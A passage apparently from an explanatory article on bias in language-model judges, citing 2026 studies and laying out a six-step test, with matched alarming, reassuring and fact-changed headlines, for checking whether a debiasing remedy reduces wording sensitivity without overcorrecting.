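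Five runs of each scoring step would use more compute, but the operator can reuse a rewritten text. The number of calls only roughly indicates how much compute a method uses. In Xu and colleagues' test, rewriting and the second look each took two calls per question, but rewriting used more than four times as many tokens.

### Testing a scoring system

A remedy should make scores less sensitive to wording without making them less sensitive to facts. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes prompts that stopped commercial judges from favouring answers merely because they had citations. The judges still recognised at least 93 percent of clear errors. However, when both answers were correct but one had more complete support, a judge told to be strict might call them a tie.

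Tests of a remedy need to measure false alarms as well as detections. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found that an incomplete record caused judges to miss problems in documents. Telling the judges about the record's limits restored most of the lost detections in three of the four, but their false alarms on decoys also returned.

The following test would cover these problems for a system that scores the severity of news events:

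1. **Write matched versions.** Choose 100 stories, half about minor events and half about severe ones, that are invented or more recent than the model's knowledge cutoff. Write each headline in plain, alarming and reassuring wording, and have someone check that the facts match. Using alarming words on minor and severe events alike makes it possible to detect a model that has simply learned to mark them down.

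2. **Change some facts.** Write a fourth headline for each story that keeps the plain wording but changes the severity. Make large changes in half of the stories, such as 48 injuries to 4, and smaller ones in the rest, such as 48 to 30.

3. **Repeat the scoring.** Score all 400 headlines five times each in fresh runs, which takes 2,000 calls.

4. **Compare by story.** Average the five scores for each headline, take the difference between versions of the same story, and calculate the confidence interval from the 100 differences. If these have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the test has about an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.3.

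5. **Decide beforehand what size of shift matters.** A very consistent judge can show a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median language-model judge from 2026 was biased in six of twelve tests when the threshold was 2 percent of verdicts, and in three when it was 10 percent.

6. **Repeat the test with the remedy.** The gap between alarming and reassuring headlines should shrink, and alarming headlines should not start scoring below plain ones. The changed facts should still move the scores, including the smaller changes. A remedy that adds one call to every score needs 4,000 calls for this step, bringing the total to 6,000.

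To catch overcorrection in a judge that chooses between two answers, the tester should attach the misleading cue to the right answer in half the cases and to the wrong answer in the other half.
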